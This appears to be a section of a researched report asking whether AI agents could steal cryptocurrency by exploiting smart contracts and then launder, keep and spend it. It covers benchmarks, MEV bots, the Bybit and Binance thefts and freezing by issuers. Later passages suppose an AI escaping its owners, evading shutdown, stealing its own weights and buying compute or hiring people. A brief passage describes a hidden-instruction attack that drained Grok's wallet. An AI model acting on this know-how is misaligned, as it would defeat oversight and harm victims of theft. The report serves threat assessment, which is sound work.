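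The Truebit thief was methodical and may well have used AI, but a patient person with a decompiler could have carried out the theft without it. Anthropic's test makes it less likely that an AI agent acted unaided, because the two models that could exploit the flaw were released after the theft, and the older Claude models failed in eight attempts. A model from another company might have managed it, or an older model might have helped a person read the code.

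In the spring of 2026, some people in the industry blamed the release of new AI models for a rise in attacks. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) rejects this as speculation, because investigators had not confirmed that AI was used in any smart contract exploit that quarter. Stephen Ajayi, a researcher at the company, says attackers do use language models to deceive people, look for known kinds of flaws and write exploit scripts faster, but he sees no evidence that AI has produced a new kind of attack. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence either way, since a thief who used a model in private would leave little for investigators to find.

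If AI had made flaws much easier to search for, we would expect many more small thefts, because contracts that were once not worth the effort would become targets. The data for early 2026 somewhat fit this pattern. According to BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking*, attackers exploited code flaws 28 times in the first quarter and took $86.2 million. In the second quarter, Hacken counted 44 such thefts totaling $87.7 million, so the average theft fell from about $3.1 million to $2.0 million.

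Two quarters of data are weak evidence of a trend, and the number of thefts depends on which small ones each company counts. For the first half of 2026, CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) counted 344 incidents of all kinds and Hacken only 111, although their total losses were similar, at $1.31 billion and $1.25 billion. Hacken's figure for losses from code flaws in the second quarter was also only a third of the figure for the same quarter of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of AI attacks big enough to threaten the whole industry.

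### Stolen keys and deceived staff

Code flaws caused about 11% of the losses in the second quarter. Stolen keys and compromised infrastructure caused 88.3%, or $674.9 million, in only 21 incidents. Hacken attributes the two largest to North Korea. Attackers spent about six months deceiving team members at the trading protocol Drift into approving transactions in advance, then emptied its vaults of $285 million in about 12 minutes. KelpDAO lost $292 million because it relied on a single checker to confirm transfers from other blockchains, and the attackers fed that checker false data. An ordinary code audit would not have caught either problem.

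Deception also caused most of the losses in the first quarter, when phishing and similar tricks took $306 million. A single scam against the owner of a hardware wallet, a device that stores keys offline, accounted for $282 million of that. Hacken's total rose to $1.18 billion across 107 incidents in the third quarter. Hacken names attacks on outside suppliers, smart contracts and keys as the main causes.

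Xiao and colleagues write that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own, but their benchmark supports this only for flaws in code. In simulation, the agents took $4.6 million, about 0.14% of the $3.4 billion that thieves stole in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures cited by The Record.

AI could still contribute to the larger thefts. Deceiving a protocol's staff over six months mostly requires writing plausible messages, which language models do well. Models are also getting better at breaking into the ordinary computers where people keep keys. Cheng and colleagues describe a test with 898 known flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview gained unauthorised control through the intended flaw 157 times, and the earlier Opus 4.6 did so 15 times.

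AI agents that hold money can also be exploited. In May 2026, someone sent the chatbot Grok a hidden instruction, and a connected system moved about $174,000 in tokens out of Grok's wallet without checking where the order came from. The attacker returned the tokens within minutes.

### Audits, bounties and rescues

Developers can run the same agents on their own code before they publish it. In Peng and colleagues' test, all or nearly all of the agents spotted the flaw in six of the 22 robbed contracts, so a cheap scan might have prevented more than a quarter of these thefts. Hacken reports that a language model helped find a flaw that had been in the cryptocurrency Zcash for four years.

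AI agents can report no flaws in code that has them. The best agent missed more than half of EVMbench's flaws. All 26 tested agent configurations missed a rounding error in the DeFi project Abracadabra, the same kind of mistake that the Balancer attacker exploited. In another project, Opus 4.6 marked the flawed part of the code as secure. The benchmark also doesn't penalise false alarms, which developers would have to spend time checking. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter, with human auditors looking for flaws that depend on how a particular protocol works. Peng did the research as an intern at BlockSec, a security company, and Anthropic sells the models that did best on SCONE-bench, so both groups have a stake in the results.

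Once a contract is public, attackers have an economic advantage over people who search for flaws to earn a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting one. Gervais and Zhou assume that both sides pay c = $3 to scan a contract, that a fraction ρ = 0.1% of contracts have a flaw worth V dollars, and that each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker expects to make

ρV/2 − c

per scan, while a defender who receives a bounty of 10% expects only a tenth of the first term, minus the same cost. The attacker breaks even when V is $6,000 and the defender when V is $60,000. Successful attackers can also pay for ten times as many further scans.

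The calculation applies to freelance bounty hunters. A developer who scans a contract before publishing it has no competitors in finding a flaw, and could lose all of V if one is missed. Under the same assumptions, the scan is worth paying $3 for whenever more than $3,000 is at stake, if it reliably finds the flaw.

Half of the flaws that Gervais and Zhou could date stayed open for more than 24 days before the theft, so defenders who scan published contracts often have some time to act. Gervais and Zhou estimated that A1 with its best model would produce an exploit before the real attacker in 46.5% of cases if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and in 21% if it started a week later.

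Finding a flaw first doesn't help if nobody responds to the warning. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of the contract with the faulty calculator and got no answer. Xiao's team was arranging with the security group SEAL to rescue the money when an anonymous volunteer withdrew it and returned it to its owners. The team couldn't find a way to contact the developer of the other contract, which the real attacker stole from.

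Old contracts are another weak point. When a protocol moves to a new version, it usually removes the old one from its website, but the old contract stays on the blockchain and may still hold customers' money. Audits and bounties then tend to cover only the new version. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers took about $7.4 million from retired contracts of Aztec, Thetanuts and Raydium. Searching a contract for flaws costs around a dollar, so an attacker can afford to search thousands of old ones. The owners can search them for the same price, and they already know where their contracts are.

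## Who takes the profit when rivals can see a transaction coming?

An AI agent that has found a flaw in a smart contract still has to send a transaction to exploit it. On many blockchains, rival programs can read that transaction before it takes effect and try to exploit the flaw first. They also try to get ahead of ordinary trades. The profit from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

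### Why the order of trades is worth money

In the simplest case, someone sends a transaction to a few computers in the Ethereum network, which pass it on to the rest. The transaction then waits in the *mempool*, the collection of transactions not yet in a block. Whoever produces the next block decides which of them to include and in what order. *Miners* did this until September 2022, when Ethereum replaced them with *validators*, who lock up ETH as security and take turns proposing blocks. Transactions that pay higher fees usually go first, so a trader can get ahead of another by paying more.

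Each trade in an automated market maker changes the price for the next one. In the earlier example, the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 dollar tokens, and without fees, the product of the two amounts must stay the same. A customer's order to buy ETH with $100,000 is waiting in the mempool. A bot sees the order, buys ETH with $100,000 of its own just before the customer does, and sells it just after.

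| Step | ETH in pool | Dollars in pool | Trader receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | |
| The bot buys | 952.4 | 2,100,000 | 47.6 ETH |
| The customer buys | 909.1 | 2,200,000 | 43.3 ETH |
| The bot sells | 956.7 | 2,090,498 | $109,502 |

This is a *sandwich trade*. The bot gains about $9,500. Without the bot, the customer would have received 47.6 ETH, so the customer is 4.3 ETH worse off, or about $8,700 at the original price. The rest of the bot's gain comes from the traders who later push the pool's price back to $2,000, because the bot leaves them a smaller price gap to profit from.

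Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If this customer accepts no less than 99% of the 47.6 ETH, the bot can spend only about $10,300 before the customer's trade, and its gain drops to about $1,050. If it spends more, the customer's trade fails and the bot is left with ETH bought at a price it pushed up itself. The bot can read the minimum in the waiting transaction, so it doesn't have to guess.

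### Bidding for first place

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term MEV, which then stood for "miner extractable value", and recorded bots competing for it. In November 2018 someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. A bot could make about $267 by buying the token from another trader and selling it to this person in a single transaction. Two bots competed for this trade, making 85 bids in less than 14 seconds by resending their transactions with higher fees. The winning bid came after 4.9 seconds and cost about $5. The loser paid about $1.50 for a transaction that failed. Both bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds, presumably because neither had yet detected that the contest was over.

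Bots had made at least $6 million from such trades by early 2019. The winner typically kept 65% of the revenue after fees, partly because most opportunities attracted only one bot.

Daian and colleagues also lost their own advantage. In 2017 they tested a bot that they estimated could make about $2,500 a day, and published a report on the method. Other bots soon outcompeted theirs, and most of the profitable bots in their 2019 data had started shortly after the report. They lost nearly all their profit to people who had read their work, compared with a loss of about half the returns for published stock-market patterns. The researchers later released a tool for reducing transaction fees, which traders then needed in order to compete.

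*Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) measured a wider range of MEV on Ethereum between December 2018 and August 2021. The last column is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Source of profit | Number | Total profit | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandwich trades | 750,529 | $174.34 million | $232 |
| Liquidations | 31,057 | $89.18 million | $2,871 |
| Arbitrage between exchanges | 1,151,448 | $277.02 million | $241 |

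The total was $540.54 million. Qin and colleagues found these trades by looking for patterns, such as a purchase and a sale of similar size on either side of someone else's trade, so they may have missed some and misread others. The total also includes both useful and harmful trades, since arbitrage keeps prices on different exchanges in line and a sandwich makes a customer pay more.

### A rescue in the dark forest

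A bot can also take a profit that it wasn't looking for. Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020) describes how Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos tried to rescue about $12,000 in tokens that someone had sent to a contract by mistake. Anyone could withdraw the tokens by calling one of the contract's functions, but nobody had done so for about eight hours. Robinson feared that his transaction would show bots where the money was. The title refers to a science fiction novel in which anyone who reveals their position is destroyed.

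The rescuers tried to hide the withdrawal by using two contracts. The first would withdraw the tokens, but only after the second had switched it on, so the withdrawal would fail if a bot tested it alone. The activation and the withdrawal had to be in the same block, but the service the rescuers used to reach the network kept rejecting the withdrawal because it looked certain to fail. In their hurry, they let it go into a later block. By then the first contract was switched on, and within seconds a bot had copied the withdrawal and taken the tokens.

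The tokens had been safe for hours while the opportunity was public, but were stolen seconds after someone acted on it. Finding the opportunity required understanding how the exchange worked, but stealing it from the rescuers did not. *SoK* (2026), a history of MEV, describes a later rescue that saved $9.6 million by sending the transaction directly to a miner, so it never entered the mempool.

### Copying without understanding

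In the simplest copying method, a bot takes a waiting transaction, replaces the sender's address with its own wherever it appears, and runs the result on a private copy of the blockchain. If the bot's balance goes up, it sends the copy with a higher fee. Qin and colleagues applied this method to 883 million past transactions. It would have worked on only 0.02% of them but would have earned $35.37 million. Almost three quarters of that, measured in ETH, would have come from three transactions that seem to have exploited a flawed contract.

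Traders responded by writing contracts that run only when called from their owner's address. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2023) presents APE, a program built to get around such checks. APE privately runs a waiting transaction and records which contracts the transaction uses and who receives the money. It then runs a version with its own address and finds where that version fails. APE copies the contract responsible, changes the instructions that blocked it, redirects the money to itself, and tests the new version before sending anything. This took 0.07 seconds on average.

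In a simulation of the year to July 2022, APE and the simpler method together would have earned $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on Binance Smart Chain. About half of the Ethereum total came from 13 known attacks on DeFi protocols, where APE would have copied thieves or people rescuing the money. Another $28.58 million came from one flawed contract. These sums are upper estimates of what a real bot would have made, because the simulation assumed a miner who saw every transaction, could always go first and had no rival with the same program.

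APE can't invent an attack, copy a strategy spread over several separate transactions, or forge a signature that a contract requires. But it shows that a system needs little understanding to take money from one that understands more. An AI agent might spend an hour working out a subtle exploit, at a cost of a dollar or so per contract searched, and lose the proceeds to a program that copies the exploit without understanding it.

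### Bait for bots

A bot that reacts to any apparent profit is easy to predict, and in March 2021 the trader Nathan Worsley used this against sandwich bots. He created a token called Salmonella, which worked normally for him but gave anyone else only a tenth of the tokens they bought, while its public log recorded the full amount. Worsley then placed purchases that looked ideal for a sandwich, with low fees and a generous limit on price. Bots bought Salmonella ahead of him. He told CoinDesk (2021) that their sales then failed, leaving them with the token.

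Worsley took more than 100 ETH from the bots of one mining pool, Ethermine, within hours. The token's code was on the blockchain for anyone to read, but the bots had relied on the log. After a few days, the bots' owners had changed them to detect the trick, and it stopped making money.

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds in April 2023. Their method depended on how Ethereum's blocks are now made. Most validators no longer arrange transactions themselves. *Searchers*, the traders who look for MEV, send bundles of transactions to companies called *builders*, which assemble whole blocks and bid for a validator to use them. A *relay* passes blocks from builders to validators. It shows the validator only a block's header, a short summary, and reveals the transactions after the validator has signed the header, because a validator who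 saw the searchers' trades earlier could take the profit.

According to prosecutors, the brothers ran their own validators and placed bait trades in rarely traded tokens. Bots spent millions buying the tokens ahead of those trades. They bundled their purchases with their sales, which kept them safe only as long as nobody could separate the two. When one of the brothers' validators had its turn to propose a block, it sent the relay a signed header with false entries, and a bug led the relay to reveal the block's contents in return. The brothers then made a different block, in which the bots' purchases still went through but the brothers sold their own tokens before the bots could sell.

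The trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted both men a year later. She ruled that prosecutors had not shown any false statement that mattered to the outcome, which wire fraud requires. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false entries in the header did not affect the relay's behaviour. Clarke added that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, and that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral. As in Avraham Eisenberg's case, a fraud charge failed because the defendants had exploited what a program allowed.

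### Private channels

*When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 article on the forum of MEV-services developer Flashbots, says that 85% of trades on decentralized exchanges, and 95% of their volume, bypass the mempool through private channels. A builder that receives a trade this way can include it in a block without first showing it to other bots. The trader has to trust the builder not to exploit or leak the trade.

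Sandwich bots now seem to keep very little profit. In March 2026 a public dashboard showed that they had made $4.75 million in 30 days and paid $1.40 million in fees. But the article traces $4.70 million of the profit to three trades in nearly worthless tokens. In one of them, a customer spent $1.44, but the dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million because it did not account for the token's 90% fee on every trade. Without the three trades, the bots' profit was roughly $50,000, or less than a dollar per sandwich. Flashbots has an interest in showing that such trading does little harm, but anyone can check the three trades on the blockchain.

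The fees were therefore almost 30 times the bots' remaining profit, because searchers bid against each other. Suppose two searchers find the same opportunity, and one can make $10,000 from it and the other $9,000. The first has to bid about $9,000 to be sure of winning, and keeps about $1,000. If the second could make only $2,000, the first would keep about $8,000. Builders and validators therefore get more of the money when the searchers are more evenly matched.

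Searchers do better when few others can compete. Sarenche and Liu (2026), in *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, cite a finding that eleven searchers accounted for more than 80% of arbitrage volume between decentralized exchanges and company-run ones, and two of them for almost half. This kind of arbitrage can't fit into one transaction, because one of its two trades happens outside the blockchain. The searcher needs capital in both places and may lose money if the price moves between the trades.

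### A few builders

Block building is even more concentrated. In late 2022, no builder made more than a fifth of Ethereum's blocks. From January 2024 to April 2025, the top three builders made 85.9% of blocks, according to *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025). Sarenche and Liu report that one company, Titan, made about half of all blocks in May 2026.

Exclusive deals are one reason new builders struggle to compete. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, sorted two years of Ethereum transactions into 164,249 streams, each aimed at a particular contract. Only 75 of these streams went mainly to favoured builders, but they supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. A new builder needs such streams to win blocks, but the traders behind them prefer a builder that already wins many.

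Researchers disagree about whether ending these deals would be enough. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) presents a model in which building stays competitive if all builders have equally fast connections and see the same transactions. But Zhang and colleagues found that the leading builders' market share no longer rises and falls with their income from exclusive streams. They blame the system's design, which favours large builders and gives them better information. On either account, a newcomer would start at a disadvantage that a better trading program couldn't remove.

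### Language models as searchers and targets

A language model is too slow to compete directly, since it may take seconds to answer and a rival bot needs only milliseconds. In *EVAGE*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a team of AI agents write the bots in advance. Most of the bots could plan a trade in well under a second, while a targeted transaction waits 23 to 35 seconds in Ethereum's mempool.

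Wen and colleagues tested the bots on more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of three blockchains. The agents produced five new variants of known strategies, which raised revenue by between 2% and about 1,500%, and moved existing strategies to other exchanges and blockchains. Language model fees for the whole job were less than $60. The variants used known sequences of trades but searched more thoroughly for the best trade size, using a method already in the code the agents had been given.

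The largest gains may not be real, because most of the reported profit in the study's main example came from the difference between two exchange rates. In that example, a customer sold several hundred ETH to a pool, which lowered the price, and the bot then bought ETH there. A standard bot spent $238,026 and made 9.8 ETH, while the new variant spent $1,904,211 and made 71.3 ETH. But Wen and colleagues converted dollars at a daily rate of about $2,876 per ETH, while the pool's price just before the sale was about $2,596. At that price, the standard bot made about 0.9 ETH and the new variant lost a little.

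The tests also assumed unlimited capital, and they replayed old blocks, so no rival could respond. On the Balancer exchange, a new variant usually bought so much before the victim that the victim's trade failed. The variant made money in only six cases, compared with 100 for the simpler strategy it was meant to improve.

The agents' speed at adapting strategies may be more valuable. Wen and colleagues note that a new blockchain is especially profitable at first because few bots operate on it. Human searchers took about a month to adapt to one called zkSync, while the agents needed at most 2.4 hours to move a strategy to Binance Smart Chain. This advantage would shrink once other searchers used similar agents.

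AI agents that trade for other reasons can become victims of MEV. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that an agent that trades often will steadily lose money if it treats MEV as a rare problem. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026) says that many agents respond to public information in nearly the same way each time, so a searcher can predict what they will buy and buy it first. An agent can make itself harder to predict by acting partly at random, but it will then sometimes pass up its best trade. The 1,544 memecoin vaults that bought the same token within an hour would have been an obvious target.

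### What reading the rules is worth

A sandwich bot and a thief attacking a smart contract both work from rules that they can read in full and test in private, but the bot has rivals who can do the same. They can copy a transaction in a tenth of a second and a strategy within days. A fast connection, capital on several exchanges and a good relationship with a leading builder are much harder to copy. An AI system with only an informational model would therefore probably earn little from sandwiches or arbitrage on Ethereum, though it might do better for a while on a new blockchain.

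The same system could still protect an exploit from copying bots by sending it through a private channel. People who rescue money already do this. In the imitation study, 10 of the 12 rescue transactions had gone privately to miners. But a builder can read the transactions it receives and put its own copy first. A thief who avoids the mempool therefore has to trust one of a few companies not to steal the money. Those companies' main reason not to steal it is that other searchers would stop sending them trades.

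## Can an AI system keep and spend the money it takes?

An AI agent that gets an exploit past the copying bots ends up with tokens at an address on a public ledger. It then has to turn those tokens into something useful, a problem human thieves also face. The best evidence comes from North Korea, whose hackers caused almost 90% of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, according to Chainalysis figures cited in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

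### From a stolen token to a bank account

Suppose a thief takes $1 million in ether and $1 million in USDC. USDC is a *stablecoin*, a token designed to keep a fixed price, in this case one dollar. If Circle, the US company that issues USDC, blocks the thief's address, the USDC contract will reject any transfer of those tokens. Ether has no issuer, so the thief can still move it, but the ledger records every transfer. An exchange that receives some of the ether can trace where it came from, ask the customer to explain, and freeze the account. If the exchange pays out anyway, the bank that receives the money can also ask the customer where it came from.

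| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving tokens between addresses | Tracing companies and police | Identify the addresses and warn others | They can't stop a transfer |
| Holding a token that has an issuer | The issuer | Block the address | Bitcoin and ether have no issuer |
| Selling tokens on an exchange | The exchange | Check the customer's identity and freeze the account | Some exchanges don't check |
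| Receiving bank money | The bank | Hold the payment or close the account | It may not see what happened on the blockchain |

Tracing is fast at first. After the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes, according to Hacken. Tracing gets harder when thieves use a *mixer*, a service that combines many people's payments. If ten people each put in one bitcoin and each take one out at a new address, an observer with no other clues has a one-in-ten chance of matching a given payment to its owner.

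Exchanges and other *off-ramps*, which turn cryptocurrency into bank money, goods or services, are the main places to intercept ether and bitcoin. But an exchange can act only after the money arrives. One exchange told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that the technology doesn't let it block incoming deposits and that it can only investigate the customer afterwards.

### Who may freeze what

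Governments mostly freeze tokens by ordering or asking companies to do it. US sanctions law bars Americans and US companies from dealing in the property of people and groups on a government list, which includes North Korean hackers. A US exchange or token issuer that finds such property must freeze it.

The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025 that takes effect by 18 January 2027, goes further for dollar stablecoins. Issuers must be technically able to freeze their tokens and must obey lawful orders to do so. They must also run anti-money-laundering checks, as banks do. US exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's tokens only if that issuer also complies with such orders. However, most people who hold a stablecoin got it from someone other than the issuer, so the issuer has never checked who they are.

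The *travel rule* is an international standard from the Financial Action Task Force, a body that governments set up to fight money laundering. When an exchange sends cryptocurrency to another exchange for a customer, it must pass on information about the sender and the recipient, as banks do with wire transfers. Each country must write the rule into its own law, and enforcement is uneven. The rule applies to companies, so it doesn't cover a transfer between two people, or two programs, that hold their own keys.

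Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether at an address whose owner controls the key. The operators of some DeFi services also say they can't block anyone, because their contracts run without them. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power under sanctions law to block smart contracts that nobody can change, because they aren't property. The FBI therefore relies partly on requests when it publishes the addresses of stolen funds. For example, its *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) "encourages" exchanges, DeFi services and others to block transactions involving those addresses.

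### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether and a closely related token from Bybit. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, then published running totals of what had happened to the money. ForkLog (2025) reported his figures for 4 March, and a second ForkLog (2025) article reported those for 20 March. *27% of Bybit Hacked Funds Have ‘Gone Dark’* (Devitt, 2025) gave the figures for late April.

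| Date | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March 2025 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| By 22 April 2025 | 68.6% | Over 27% | 3.8% |

The amount that investigators could no longer trace fell at first, perhaps because they found some of the money again. It then rose steeply as the hackers sent more of the money through mixers. Tracing the money also did little to stop the hackers from moving it. By 4 March they had already turned 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, spread over almost 7,000 wallets.

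The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the thousands of transactions as an attempt to overwhelm the people tracing them. More than $1 billion had been laundered within six months, according to Elliptic, a tracing company cited in Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026). The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* says that over 80% of the total disappeared into decentralized platforms and to Chinese money launderers.

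In August 2026, a year and a half after the theft, Bybit said in a press release carried by the news agency AAP that it had recovered about $48.4 million. Another $30.5 million was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians. Together, these amounts are about 5% of what the hackers took. By then, German authorities had dismantled eXch, an exchange that didn't check identities, but about $200 million of the stolen money had already passed through it.

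### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than four times as much from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, as had been stolen from Bybit. They moved about $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to the tracing company TRM Labs, quoted in the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for both thefts.

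This time the stablecoin issuers made a large difference by freezing about $1.8 billion. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Early estimates of everything frozen ranged from about $2.7 billion, in TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026), to Binance's figure of roughly $3 billion.

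The most detailed later figures come from Elliptic, which puts the theft at $6.43 billion. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports Elliptic's count for 20 November:

| Where the money was | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion |
| Still at addresses linked to the theft | $2.35 billion |
| Neither of these | About $1.23 billion |

The last figure, $1.23 billion, is what remains after subtracting the other two, and investigators may still be following part of it. Elliptic had traced at least $149 million into *coinjoins*, a kind of mixing in which many people combine their bitcoin payments into one transaction. About 90% of those bitcoins had gone through since 17 November, so the hackers were speeding up. But Elliptic saw few signs that anyone had turned the money into usable cash.

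Binance had not confirmed recovering any of the stolen money. It had refilled its accounts by 13 November with its own money and its insurance funds, though the headline of Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026) might suggest that it got the stolen money back. An independent investigator counted about $32 million as recovered, because the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, had moved it out of the hackers' reach. That money can't be moved again until the network's members vote on it. The intervention shows that ether is easier to seize on some networks than on others, because some have a committee with emergency powers.

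A court in Abu Dhabi also issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion on 18 November, covering about 26,000 addresses. Such an order gives exchanges and other companies that come across the money a legal reason to freeze it, but it can't move any bitcoin itself.

### Why so much more got stuck

| | Bybit | Binance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 3.8% after two months | 44% after three weeks |
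| Confirmed recovered | $48.4 million by August 2026 | Nothing by 22 November 2026 |
| Lost from sight | 7.6% after four weeks, over 27% after two months | At least 2% after three weeks |

Much of the difference comes from what the hackers took. Everything stolen from Bybit was ether or a token tied to it, while more than a quarter of the money stolen from Binance was in the stablecoins USDT and USDC. About 23% of the other money from Binance was also frozen, so something else must have helped. The US Secret Service says it was working with companies to identify and freeze the money within minutes.

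The size of the Binance theft probably helped too. Selling $823 million of USDC for ether at a decent price takes time, and Circle needed only 40 minutes to respond. A thief with $20,000 could finish the exchange almost at once, and fewer people would be looking. An AI system that robbed small contracts might therefore keep a larger share of what it took, but the sums would be much smaller.

Of the money stolen in the 255 thefts that the tracing company Global Ledger counted in 2025, 9.5% was frozen and 6.5% was returned to its owners, BeInCrypto reports. Nearly half was still unspent when the company did its analysis. More than a third of the $4.04 billion stolen came from Bybit, according to Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* (2026), so these percentages depend heavily on one case.

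Thieves who hold on to stolen bitcoin also risk a fall in its price. About 2,300 bitcoins that Elliptic traced to the Binance theft were worth $175 million in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Two weeks later, Elliptic valued a similar number of bitcoins in coinjoins at $149 million. A stablecoin would have held its value, but its issuer could have frozen it.

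North Korea has help that an AI system would lack. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that this group quickly hands stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. Moving the tokens takes much less skill, and ordinary software seems to have done it after the Binance theft, using a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thinks people were supervising a program rather than leaving the work to an AI agent. It is harder to find a network of people who will exchange stolen tokens for money and who expect to do business with the same client again.

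### Agents with their own wallets

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency gives AI agents ways to do harm that bank money doesn't, and groups them under three headings.

*Autonomy* means that an agent's payments may be impossible to stop or reverse. Marino and Juels imagine an agent, told to increase its holdings, that launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep attracting victims even after someone shut the agent down.

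*Anonymity* means investigators may be unable to link a payment to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent made it. The same problem has come up with supposed AI traders and thefts attributed to AI. If an agent that has escaped its owners trades quietly to raise money, its transactions look like anyone else's.

*Automaticity* means that a smart contract can pay a supplier as soon as it has evidence that the supplier has done the work. Suppose an agent puts $10,000 into a contract that pays for a month of computing. The supplier doesn't have to trust the agent, because the money is already in the contract, and doesn't have to know that the customer is a program. Marino and Juels worry about criminal suppliers as well as honest ones who would have refused if they had known they were working for a program.

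This position paper relies mostly on evidence of what people have done with cryptocurrency. Its claim that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" is too strong, as Tether and Circle showed a few months later. Marino and Juels acknowledge elsewhere that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, that exchanges can identify customers, and that Ethereum's users have rolled back the ledger at least once. Their argument is stronger for an agent that keeps its money in ether or bitcoin and buys only from people who accept them.

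Juels also co-edited a June 2026 survey of cryptocurrency and AI that more than two dozen researchers wrote for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). The survey discusses the idea of "unstoppable autonomous agents" but says that having a wallet doesn't make an agent independent.

An agent runs on somebody's computer, and the computer's owner can usually switch it off, or copy its secret key and take the money. If the agent relies on a commercial model, the company that runs the model can close the account. Some developers put agents inside protected hardware that even the computer's owner can't read. That protects the key, but the owner can still switch the agent off. Spreading an agent over many computers would make this harder, though it isn't clear how much that would cost. The University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO* says that few studies have measured whether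 decentralizing AI lowers costs for the companies that provide it or for their users.

Someone else can also get the keys to stolen cryptocurrency long after the theft. DSHR's Blog (2022) recounts how police solved the 2016 theft of about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex by decrypting a file that listed the keys. They seized 94,636 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion, more than five years after the theft.

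### What the money would buy

An AI system would most obviously buy computing power, which would let it run more copies of itself or of another model. Suppose a server with eight high-end AI chips costs $24 an hour to rent, or about $210,000 a year, and the seller accepts cryptocurrency. The table applies that price to the gains from attacks on smart contracts and to the Binance money that nobody has frozen.

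| Source of money | Amount | What it would rent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's search of 2,849 live contracts, simulated profit | $218 | One server for nine hours |
| A typical small flaw in SCONE-bench | $22,000 | One server for 38 days |
| All the newer flaws that agents exploited in SCONE-bench | $4.6 million | 22 servers for a year |
| The theft from Truebit | $26.2 million | 125 servers for a year |
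| Binance money still at the hackers' addresses | $2.35 billion | 11,200 servers for a year |

The money from one good exploit would therefore keep a small group of agents running for a long time. Most agents in public trading contests lost money, so those contests are not a comparable source of income.

Training a new model costs far more than running one. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $208 million at the same price. The money stolen from Truebit would pay for an eighth of that. The $208 million excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

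Renting 11,200 servers unnoticed would be much harder than renting one. Few companies have that many to spare, and those that do would want to know who was renting them. The system would also need a model to run on the servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a system based on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights.

An AI agent can also use the money to hire people. The $26.2 million from Truebit would pay about 260 people $100,000 each for a year. Some freelancers already accept cryptocurrency, and remote workers may never meet their client. Workers can do things the agent can't, such as signing a lease or visiting a building, but any of them might become suspicious and call the police.

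### A person to pass the checks

AI systems aren't legal persons, so a bank account has to belong to a human or a company, and banks ask who controls a company. An AI agent could try to pass the bank's checks under a false identity. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The best models tested could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

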